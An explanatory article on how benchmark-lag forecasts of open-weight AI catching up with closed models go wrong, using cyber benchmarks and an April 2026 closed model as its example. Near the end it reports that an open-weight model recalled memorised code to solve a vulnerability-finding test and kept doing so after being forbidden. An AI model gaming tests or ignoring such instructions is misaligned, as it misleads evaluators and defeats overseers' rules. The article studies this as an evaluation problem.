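# How forecasts of AI catch-up based on benchmark lags go wrong

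## What is a benchmark-lag forecast, and how is one made?

A benchmark-lag forecast estimates when an AI capability will become available outside the companies that first built it. The forecaster measures how far, in months, models that anyone can download have trailed the leading models on standard tests, then adds that lag to the date when a leading model first showed the capability.

The method depends on the distinction between closed and open-weight models. A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude models, keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through a service, if at all. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Many of the strongest open-weight models come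 from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In an April 2026 comparison of four closed models by the trade magazine R&D World, GPT-5.4 scored 75.1 on that benchmark and Anthropic's newly announced Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.0. The frontier is the best score that any model in a given group has reached by a given date, so the announcement raised the frontier among those four models by about seven points. Closed models have one frontier and open-weight models another, and a benchmark-lag forecast starts from the time gap between them.

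People want to know when open-weight models will catch up because the release of weights is final. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can strip out the safeguards and pass on copies. The lag therefore gives cyber defenders what AISI calls "preparation time", when those with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. The date also matters to firms that might wait a few months for a cheaper model. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2.

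### The method in six steps

1. Name the capability, and the closed model that first showed it. "Cyber capability" is too loose for this. AISI tests short tasks that each call for a particular skill, such as reverse engineering, and separately tests whole attacks on a simulated network. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, yet in a 32-step attack it kept pace with that model only as far as step 11 and then stalled. The date on which the named closed model appeared is the start date.

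2. Choose a surrogate benchmark, meaning a test whose scores stand in for the capability. Hardly anyone measures a capability like "can break into a company's network unaided" on dozens of models over several years, whereas benchmark scores exist in quantity. AISI built its own surrogate from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Others use a composite, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks.

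3. Fix thresholds, the scores whose first crossing is to be dated. A common choice is every five percentage points, with finer steps where many models bunch together. The alternative is to let the open-weight models set them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, takes as a threshold the score of each open-weight model that beat all its open-weight predecessors. Of 324 models, 23 did.

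4. For each threshold, find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross it. The time between the two releases is one lag. This step takes judgement, because few benchmarks have results for every model. If an untested model would probably have crossed first, a careful forecaster throws the threshold out. A new open-weight model may also leap over several thresholds that one closed model had crossed, and counting each of them would enter the same pair of release dates several times, so the forecaster counts the pair once per benchmark.

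5. Summarise the lags, as an average, a range or a trend line.

6. Add the summary to the start date.

The last step is the whole formula:

catch-up date = start date + lag

The catch-up date is the date on which an open-weight model first matches the named closed model on the capability in question. Let C(s) be the date on which a closed model first reached the score s, and O(s) the date on which an open-weight model first did. The lag at each threshold is L(s) = O(s) − C(s), and the forecast catch-up date is S + L*, where S is the start date and L* is a summary of all the L(s). The forecast therefore takes lags from thresholds that open-weight models have already crossed and applies them to a closed model that they have not yet matched.

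For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It was the first closed model to cross several benchmark thresholds. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, and R1 was the first open-weight model to cross several of the same thresholds. The lag was therefore 130 days, or about 4.3 months. A forecaster can date this lag to September or to January, and the choice matters when other thresholds are still unmatched.

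### Months, points and what counts as arrival

A lag is a gap in months. Analysts also publish gaps in points, the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model at the same moment, and readers easily confuse the two. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the best open-weight model in June 2026 was probably GLM-5.2. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag was therefore 3.4 months and the gap in points was 9, but the lag does not show how long open-weight models will take to gain those 9 points.

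A gap in ECI points does not convert to a fixed number of months. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI reported an average gap of four months and 8 ECI points, and compared the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so converting the points to time at that pace would give about twice the lag that Epoch AI measured. The result depends on which period one uses, because the frontier advances quickly in some months and hardly at all in others.

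The size of a point can also change when an index is refitted. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI put the gap at around 7 points and compared it to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the table that accompanies the 2026 figure, o3 scores 147.27 and GPT-5 scores 150.00, a difference of less than 3 points. Such rescaling doesn't change a lag in months as long as the models keep their order, which is a good reason to forecast in months.

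A forecaster also has to choose which event counts as the arrival of a capability. Writers use "diffusion" for any of several events, which can fall weeks or months apart. The earliest is usually a matching score. If that score comes from a rival company's closed model, the capability has spread to one more company, but nobody can download it. Even a developer that intends to publish its weights may announce the results first. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai described its new model GLM-5.3 as so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A forecaster who measures to the announcement gets a lag two weeks shorter than one who measures to the release of the weights. The release is the better endpoint, since the forecast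 is usually meant to predict what people outside the developer can run.

How soon wide use or harm follows is a separate question. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited a claim from a few weeks earlier, when the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. By the end of October, after a burst of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, he was more nervous about the claim but largely stood by it. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. An attacker with a working browser exploit, for instance, still has to get people to visit the website that carries it. A benchmark lag doesn't measure how long these further stages take, so a forecast of harm needs a separate estimate of them.

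### A running example: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through the programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company shared the model with a group of large technology and finance companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plan to make the model generally available, and it expected that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. According to the company's later account in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the restricted release was meant to give defenders a head start.

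Anthropic gave no date for the end of the head start. The obvious way to estimate one is a benchmark-lag forecast, which adds a lag to the start date, 7 April 2026. Several published lags are available. Epoch AI's listing *Open-weight models* gives two average lags on the ECI, about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months on a version of the index for cyber capabilities. The lag is roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose operators withhold the questions from the public so that developers cannot easily train on them.

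| Lag | Surrogate | Catch-up date for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | ECI, October 2025 figure | 7 July 2026 |
| 4 months | ECI, May 2026 figure | 7 August 2026 |
| 6 to 7 months | ECI for cyber capabilities | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
| 8 to 10 months | Private benchmarks | 7 December 2026 to 7 February 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are seven months apart. A defender would have planned for three months of work using the shortest lag, or ten using the longest. The table also makes the forecaster's position look slightly better than it was, because only the 3-month figure had been published by the day of the announcement.

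### Where error enters

The start date is not always clear. o1-preview became available on the day OpenAI announced it, so its start date is simple to set. But many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, and there was no general release to count from. Any error in the start date carries over in full to the forecast, so a start date set three weeks too late makes the catch-up date three weeks later.

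Models are paired by their scores, so small errors in the scores can move a lag by months. Epoch AI estimates an ECI of 151.60 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, with an interval from 148.44 to 159.28. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the uncertainty is probably shared by all recent models, since their intervals are skewed in the same direction, and the shared part doesn't affect their ranking. But if Kimi K2.6's score were two points lower, it would no longer beat GPT-5, which is more than eight months older. At 151.60 it does, so it is paired with a later closed model and the lag is shorter. Even an accurate score can misstate a model's capability if the developer has trained towards the test.

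The sample of lags is small and uneven. The 23 record-setting models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* trailed their closed counterparts by between 2.2 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3). The average lag therefore depends a good deal on which releases are included.

Finally, adding the lag in the formula assumes that the next lag will resemble past ones. That assumption may not hold for Mythos Preview. AISI counted that model and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing. The lags it could measure, 4 to 7 months, came from open-weight models that had caught up with closed models released before those jumps. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

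## How much does the choice of benchmark move the date?

Between October 2025 and December 2026, analysts published lags of two to seven months. Some of that spread is real, because they compared different models at different times. But much of it comes from which benchmark they chose and how they counted the months.

Several of the estimates concern general capability. Epoch AI has measured the lag on the ECI twice. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an Artificial Analysis index with a fixed set of tests, because the tests in the firm's better-known index change between versions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares models on a general scale and a cyber scale.

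Other estimates cover cyber capability alone. Barry used the cyber version of the ECI, and AISI used its own tasks and simulated networks. The Decoder reported a figure from Lyptus Research, which measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Mozilla fitted its estimate to data from METR, a research organisation that also measures time horizons.

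| Source and date | Test | What the lag compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2023, averaged over scores | 3.5, published as "around 3" |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | The same two groups from January to May 2026, counted back from each day and averaged over days | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General scale | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, release to release | 6.1 |
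| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber scale | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, release to release | 4.3 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6; DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5; release to release | 4 and 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5, release to release | Just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Time horizons on 291 cyber tasks | Open-weight and closed models as groups | 5.7 |
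| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR data | Open-weight and closed models, by a fit | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 and closed models of March and April 2026, probably counted back from the day of analysis | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, release to release | 2.1 |

For Mythos Preview, the shortest of these lags gives a catch-up date of 10 June 2026 and the longest gives 7 November.

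### Counting back from the release or from today

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka found the model level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. On 3 December he put the lag at 93 days, although neither model had changed. He was measuring a backward lag, which is the time since closed models first reached the level of the best open-weight model. A backward lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

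The correct input to the forecasting formula is the 64 days. A forecaster who uses the backward lag instead gets a date that is too late, and the error equals the time since the open-weight leader came out.

Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months on the Cyber ECI is probably a backward lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe today's best open-weight model as level with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months ago, and the release dates fit that reading. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on the index, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and Mythos Preview at 165. Epoch AI published the comparison on 16 October 2026, 7.4 months after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and 6.3 months after Mythos Preview came out. But the weights of GLM-5.3 came out around 28 August, after the two-week delay that Axios reported. Measured to that date, the intervals are only 5.8 and 4.7 months.

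On this reading, a forecast that uses the published lag of 6 to 7 months is about seven weeks too late for this reason alone. The corrected lags move the date when open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview from October or November to between 28 August and 30 September. Those dates turned out to be too early on the same index. In mid-October, GLM-5.3 still led the open-weight models but scored five points below Mythos Preview.

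The lag also depends on whose models the reader is willing to use. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out. An organisation that can't use Chinese models therefore faces a lag nearly three times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

### How an index combines benchmarks

No single benchmark covers every model, so an index has to compare models that took different tests. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. The ECI rests on the same idea. Each model m has one unknown capability C_m, and each benchmark b has an unknown difficulty D_b and an unknown steepness a_b, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

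score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. The fitting program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the recorded ones. The C values of two models can be compared even if the models share no tests, as long as other models link their tests.

The units of these scales are a convention. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in its October 2025 edition. On CAISI's scales, a 400-point rise multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

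A single number per model works well if models that are better at mathematics are also better at everything else by a similar margin. If they aren't, the fit averages over the differences. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 in overall capability and to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was therefore 6.1 months behind in overall capability but 4.3 months behind in cyber capability, and a forecaster who used the overall lag to predict a cyber date would have predicted a date nearly two months too late.

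Epoch AI's figures differ in the opposite direction, with a lag of 4 months on the general index and a longer one on the cyber index, even after the correction for counting. Using the general lag to forecast a cyber date would then make the date too early. The two pairs of figures don't contradict each other, because they involve different open-weight models and different benchmarks, but they show that there is no standard adjustment for getting from a general lag to a narrow one. Forecasting a date for a narrow capability requires measuring the lag on tests of that capability.

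Even a specialised index may cover less than its name suggests, or leave out the part that matters most. Epoch AI built the Cyber ECI from about fifteen benchmarks, and most of them measure how well a model constructs exploits. An attacker also has to find the flaw to exploit. If open-weight models are further behind at finding flaws than at exploiting them, a catch-up date based on the Cyber ECI will be too early for the whole attack.

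Narrowing the index also leaves less data behind each score. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the Cyber ECI scores rest on only a few tests. The extreme case is a single specialised benchmark, such as Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, which uses 60 photos from three builds. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models trail by about 7 months on this test. That may be a good estimate for visual and spatial reasoning, but it would be a poor basis for a cyber forecast.

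### Short tasks and whole attacks

AISI's July 2026 study is the clearest published case of one evaluator finding two different lags for the same capability. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it picked as candidates for the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when they were released.

The first benchmark was the set of 70 short tasks, which AISI sorts by the expertise a person would typically need to solve them. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 need a practitioner, and 8 need an expert with ten years or more. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

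GLM-5.2 matched both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been released on the same day four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The pairings stayed the same when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

The second test had models attempt whole attacks on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. AISI published detailed results for one range, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and about 20 hosts and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also about seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this range must therefore be more than seven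 months, compared with five on the short tasks.

For Mythos Preview, the short tasks give a catch-up date in August or early September 2026, and the ranges give late October at the earliest. A forecast should use the benchmark that better matches the capability in question. The short tasks are the closer match if the worry is that novices will get help with individual steps. The ranges are closer to an unaided attack on a company, for which a date from the short tasks would be two to three months too early.

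AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the second problem sooner than the first. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an open-weight model that matches Opus 4.5 on them may still do worse against a real company.

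However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably slightly underestimates them and slightly overstates their lags. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by retrying a few times. AISI also warns against assuming that the cyber result holds for other capabilities.

Lyptus Research avoided the split between short and long tasks by measuring all 291 of its tasks by how long they take a human. The Decoder reports that Lyptus found open-weight models trail by 5.7 months, and that the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The two results are separate and happen to match. Together they imply that, on a steady trend, the best open-weight model can handle tasks half as long as the best closed model can at any given time.

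However, the time horizon depends heavily on the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The difference is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the trend rate. A lag of 5.7 months means little unless both groups of models had comparable budgets.

### Four months or eight points

The gap of four months and 8 ECI points that Epoch AI reported for early 2026 gives two different forecasts. By Epoch AI's own estimate the closed frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace 8 points take

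8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

and the catch-up date for Mythos Preview moves from 7 August to 3 November 2026. The 90% confidence interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, converts to anything from 6 to 9.4 months.

The two readings differ mainly because of how Epoch AI defines a match. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it draws many random samples from the benchmark results, refits the index to each and compares the two models. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up, even if it loses in the other 95%. The 8 points are the difference between the two best scores, with no such allowance.

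Epoch AI also calculated the lag under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. This raises the average lag from four months to six, so the matching rule accounts for about two of the 2.9 months between the readings. The rest is small enough to come from rounding and the uneven pace of the frontier. If closed models gained those 8 points in six months, they were improving by 16 points a year rather than 14.

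Some allowance for noise is reasonable. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 although it scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, a difference well within the noise. But the 5% test is easier for an open-weight model to pass when it has fewer results, because its score then varies more between samples. A forecaster who needs an open-weight model to be as good as Mythos Preview should use the six-month figure, because the four-month figure would be about two months too early. The four-month figure suits a defender who wants to know when the test results will stop ruling out that the two models are equal.

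The rule also makes the rise from 3 months to 4 between the two editions weak evidence that the lag grew. The October analysis averaged the distance between the two frontiers over scores, while the May analysis averaged it over days and so included the days spent waiting for the next open-weight release. The October estimate also had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later figure.

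Refitting the index can change a converted lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 134.84 in the October 2025 edition and 140.60 in the May 2026 edition, while GPT-5 scored 150 in both. The gap shrank from 15.2 points to 9.4, so at 14 points a year the converted lag drops from 13 months to 8. The refit also changed the order of some models, moving Kimi K2 from below GPT-4.1 to above it. Reordering can affect even a lag measured directly in months, because it can match an open-weight model with a different frontier model. Forecasters can avoid these problems by taking every score from one edition or by using a fixed index as Raschka did.

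### Ceilings, floors and thresholds

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on the same nine benchmarks. The results ranged from a narrow win for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model, to a 38-point lead for Mythos Preview.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Lead of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 | −2.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
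| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| CTF-Archive (security challenges) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 26.3 |
| ExploitBench (building browser exploits) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |

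The four benchmarks with the smallest differences are also the four on which both models score above 90%. Near the top of a test, even a large gain in capability can raise the score only slightly. Suppose a model solves half the tasks, and each of its three successors has ten times the odds of solving a task that the previous model had. The successors score 91%, 99% and 99.9%, which are gains of 41 points, 8 points and less than one point. On GPQA Diamond, the difference between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is smaller than the margin of error that CAISI gives for either score.

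A benchmark ceiling makes the forecast date too early, because the open-weight model appears to match a closed model that is well ahead. On SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 appeared to catch up with Mythos Preview when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, 2.3 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Four months later, the stronger GLM-5.3 still hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI. A forecaster can avoid most of this error by dropping any benchmark on which the leading models score near the maximum and within the margin of error of each other. A fitted index also helps, since its curve flattens at the top, but it can't recover a difference that the test didn't measure. Reporting results by difficulty, as AISI did for its short tasks, shows whether a match depends on easy questions.

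A benchmark's floor can also distort the date. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so a model that guesses gets about 25%, and the date a model first passes a lower threshold only shows when it was released. On a very hard test, two weak models of quite different ability can both score near zero, and a forecaster who treats them as equal will date the catch-up too early. The date comes out too late when the forecaster cares about one step of a task but the test gives credit only for completing the whole task, because an open-weight model that has mastered most of the steps still scores zero. ExploitBench addresses this by giving partial credit for 16 signs of progress, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code.

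Evenly spaced benchmark scores do not represent evenly spaced levels of capability. Going from 45% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by 1.2, whereas going from 90% to 95% multiplies them by 2.1. Thresholds set every five points are therefore further apart in capability near the top of a benchmark than in the middle. If the lag differs between those regions, the average lag depends on where the forecaster put the thresholds. Spacing them so that each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, or evenly on a fitted scale, removes this distortion.

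A lag is also too short for forecasting when an open-weight model will match a particular closed model if the closed model scored far above the threshold and the open-weight model used to measure the lag barely reached it. On the Cyber ECI, a threshold of 157 pairs GLM-5.3 with GPT-5.4 and gives a lag of 5.8 months. A threshold of 160 pairs GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, apparently the first closed model to pass that score, and gives a lag of 4.7 months. But Mythos Preview scored 165. Adding 4.7 months to its announcement date predicts that an open-weight model will match it on 28 August, which is the day the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and GLM-5.3 scored five points lower. Using the closed model's own score as the threshold avoids this error, but often no open-weight model has reached that score yet, so the lag can't be measured.

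### One benchmark or all of them

A forecaster who uses several benchmarks needs a rule for combining them. Under the most permissive rule, an open-weight model matches the closed model once it equals it on any one benchmark. By that rule, GLM-5.2 matched Mythos Preview on the day of its release because of its score on SMT 2025. The strictest rule requires a match on every benchmark, and GLM-5.2 trailed by more than 35 points on both ExploitBench and PortBench.

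The any-benchmark rule takes the earliest of several dates and the every-benchmark rule takes the latest, so both are biased even if each benchmark is fair. Suppose nine benchmarks each give the right lag on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of two months. On average, the any-benchmark forecast will then be about three months too early and the every-benchmark forecast about three months too late. Adding more benchmarks increases both errors.

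Noise is another problem for the strict rule, which requires the open-weight model to match the closed one on every benchmark. If the two models were equally capable and chance alone decided which model scored higher on each of nine benchmarks, the open-weight model would score higher on all nine only once in 512 tries. A forecaster who uses this rule should at least allow a margin of error on each benchmark.

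Which rule is more accurate depends on how the skills combine. An attacker has to both find a flaw and exploit it, so a forecast for the whole attack should require both skills. But if any one of several techniques would get the attacker in, the permissive rule is reasonable for that part of the forecast. For a broad claim such as "as capable as Mythos Preview", the median date across the benchmarks is less sensitive to outliers than the earliest or latest date.

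A forecaster can also apply the any-benchmark rule by accident. Someone who calculates dates on nine benchmarks and presents only the most striking date has usually picked from one end of the range, and readers can't correct for the eight dates they never saw. Forecasters can prevent this by naming the benchmark and the matching rule before calculating the lag, or by publishing every result. AISI put both ends of its range, "4 to 7 months", in its headline finding, so readers can go back to the two measures and choose the one that fits the capability in question.

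## Does an equal score mean an equal capability?

A forecast catch-up date can be wrong by months if an open-weight model is less capable than a closed model with the same score, even when the benchmark fits the capability and every score is exact.

Medical researchers know this problem well. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often track a surrogate endpoint that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Surrogates can mislead badly. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also increased deaths. That year the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. Once you know a patient's surrogate reading, you should learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which treatment the patient had.

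For a benchmark, the score is the surrogate and the capability is the outcome. The two groups are closed and open-weight models instead of drug and placebo. The criterion then becomes

P(capability | score, group) = P(capability | score)

so two models with the same score must be equally capable on average, whichever group they belong to.

The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose open-weight models perform like closed models that score d points lower. To match a closed model that scores s, they have to reach s + d, and if their frontier rises by r points a year, the extra d points take another d/r years:

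true lag = measured lag + d/r

A forecast that omits d/r, the group difference divided by the rate of gain, is too early by that amount. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimates that Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year. At that pace, a group difference of 3 points makes the forecast date 2.6 months too early. Testing the models more thoroughly doesn't fix this error, because the scores are already right.

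Inflated scores make the forecast catch-up date wrong only when one group's scores are inflated more than the other's. If all developers train towards the test and all their models gain the same five points, both groups cross each threshold sooner than they should, but the time between the crossings is still the right lag for a slightly lower level of capability.

A fitted index doesn't remove this bias. The formula that CAISI (2026) gives in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro works much like the one behind the ECI. It predicts success from the model's capability and the task's difficulty, with no term for the group a model belongs to. A forecaster could add such a term for each benchmark, much as exam designers check whether pupils of equal ability from different schools do equally well on a question. That would reveal an advantage that open-weight models have on some benchmarks but not others.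 But if they had the same advantage on every benchmark, the fit would rate them as more capable, and the forecaster would need evidence from outside the index to find the bias.

### Public and private benchmarks

The most extensive evidence that lags differ between groups of benchmarks comes from comparing public benchmarks with private ones. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, including the people who assemble training data. In 2026 a group of researchers collected results on nine public and eight private benchmarks and dated when models crossed score thresholds on each, which gave about 110 lags. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. For Mythos Preview, the public benchmarks give a catch-up date between 7 August and 7 October 2026, four months earlier than the private ones.

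The researchers suspect two causes. Open-weight developers may not fully filter benchmark questions out of their training data, a problem known as contamination. They may also adjust the training until the benchmark score goes up, which they can do without training on any test questions. Both raise the score more than they raise the capability, which makes the forecast date too early.

The researchers also speculate that the lag on real work is longer still. Developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so even a private benchmark may somewhat overstate their models' ability. The big closed companies probably have more varied data and more business customers to learn from, and they care less about benchmark scores. If that's right, even the forecast from private benchmarks is too early.

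However, the public and private benchmarks also differ in subject matter. Open-weight models were furthest behind on reasoning tests, but all three of those tests were private, so the data can't separate the effect of subject matter from that of secrecy. Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 also came from the models' developers. A single independent evaluator ran every model under comparable settings on only three of the nine public benchmarks and three of the eight private ones.

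Some of the biases make the private lag too long. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests are only semi-private, because it has to send the questions to closed companies' services to test their models. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in another private benchmark, FrontierMath. If this exposure helped the closed models, they crossed thresholds too soon and the measured lag is too long. Luck also lengthens the measured lag. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models have more chances of one because most benchmarks test more of them than open-weight models. Choosing which lags to include took judgement too. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to assess whether an untested model would probably have crossed a threshold first, and they overruled it in several cases, each time to include a lag.

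So the four-month difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason for caution, but a poor basis for correcting lag estimates. A cleaner method would be to write new questions to the same specification as a public benchmark, keep them secret, and test both open-weight and closed models on the old and new sets. If open-weight models scored six points lower on the new questions than on the old ones, and closed models scored two points lower, the difference between the groups would be four points.

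### What developers report and what others measure

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the measured lag can depend on who picks the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's suite, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Adding those lags to the start date for Mythos Preview gives forecast catch-up dates of 7 June and 7 December 2026.

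CAISI had committed to its list of nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results. V4 Pro was within five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on six of them, and well behind on the other three. CAISI describes two of those three as held-out and uncontaminated. V4 Pro scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on one of these, PortBench, and 46% to 63% on the other, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. But it was also 14 points behind on the security challenges of CTF-Archive, which is a public benchmark. All three are harder tests that leave plenty of room for higher scores, while several of the others are nearly saturated. Contamination probably explains part of the six-month difference between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's, and the choice of benchmarks and their ceilings probably explain the rest.

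GLM-5.2 followed a similar pattern. Z.ai placed it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

Results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, vary even more. scaling01 counted 30 wins over Opus 4.8 and 12 over Claude Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. Twenty-four of those benchmarks tested vision or tool use, and none tested cyber skills or very long documents. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 matched closed models from 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier, but on a preliminary ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

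None of these comparisons shows how an open-weight model got its answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a more direct check by the security firm Irregular, which planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed without working out why the change is dangerous. Irregular reviewed transcripts of successful runs and found that code recalled from memory had contributed to roughly 80% of them. In a separate test, Irregular forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

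In some runs, the recalled code only confirmed what the model had already found, so we can't conclude that four in five successes were false. Irregular had also seen the same behaviour in closed models, so its result casts doubt on the test as a measure of either group but doesn't show that open-weight models benefit more. We could estimate the error in a lag only if Irregular also published the rate for comparable closed models.

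### GLM-5.3 on two cyber benchmarks

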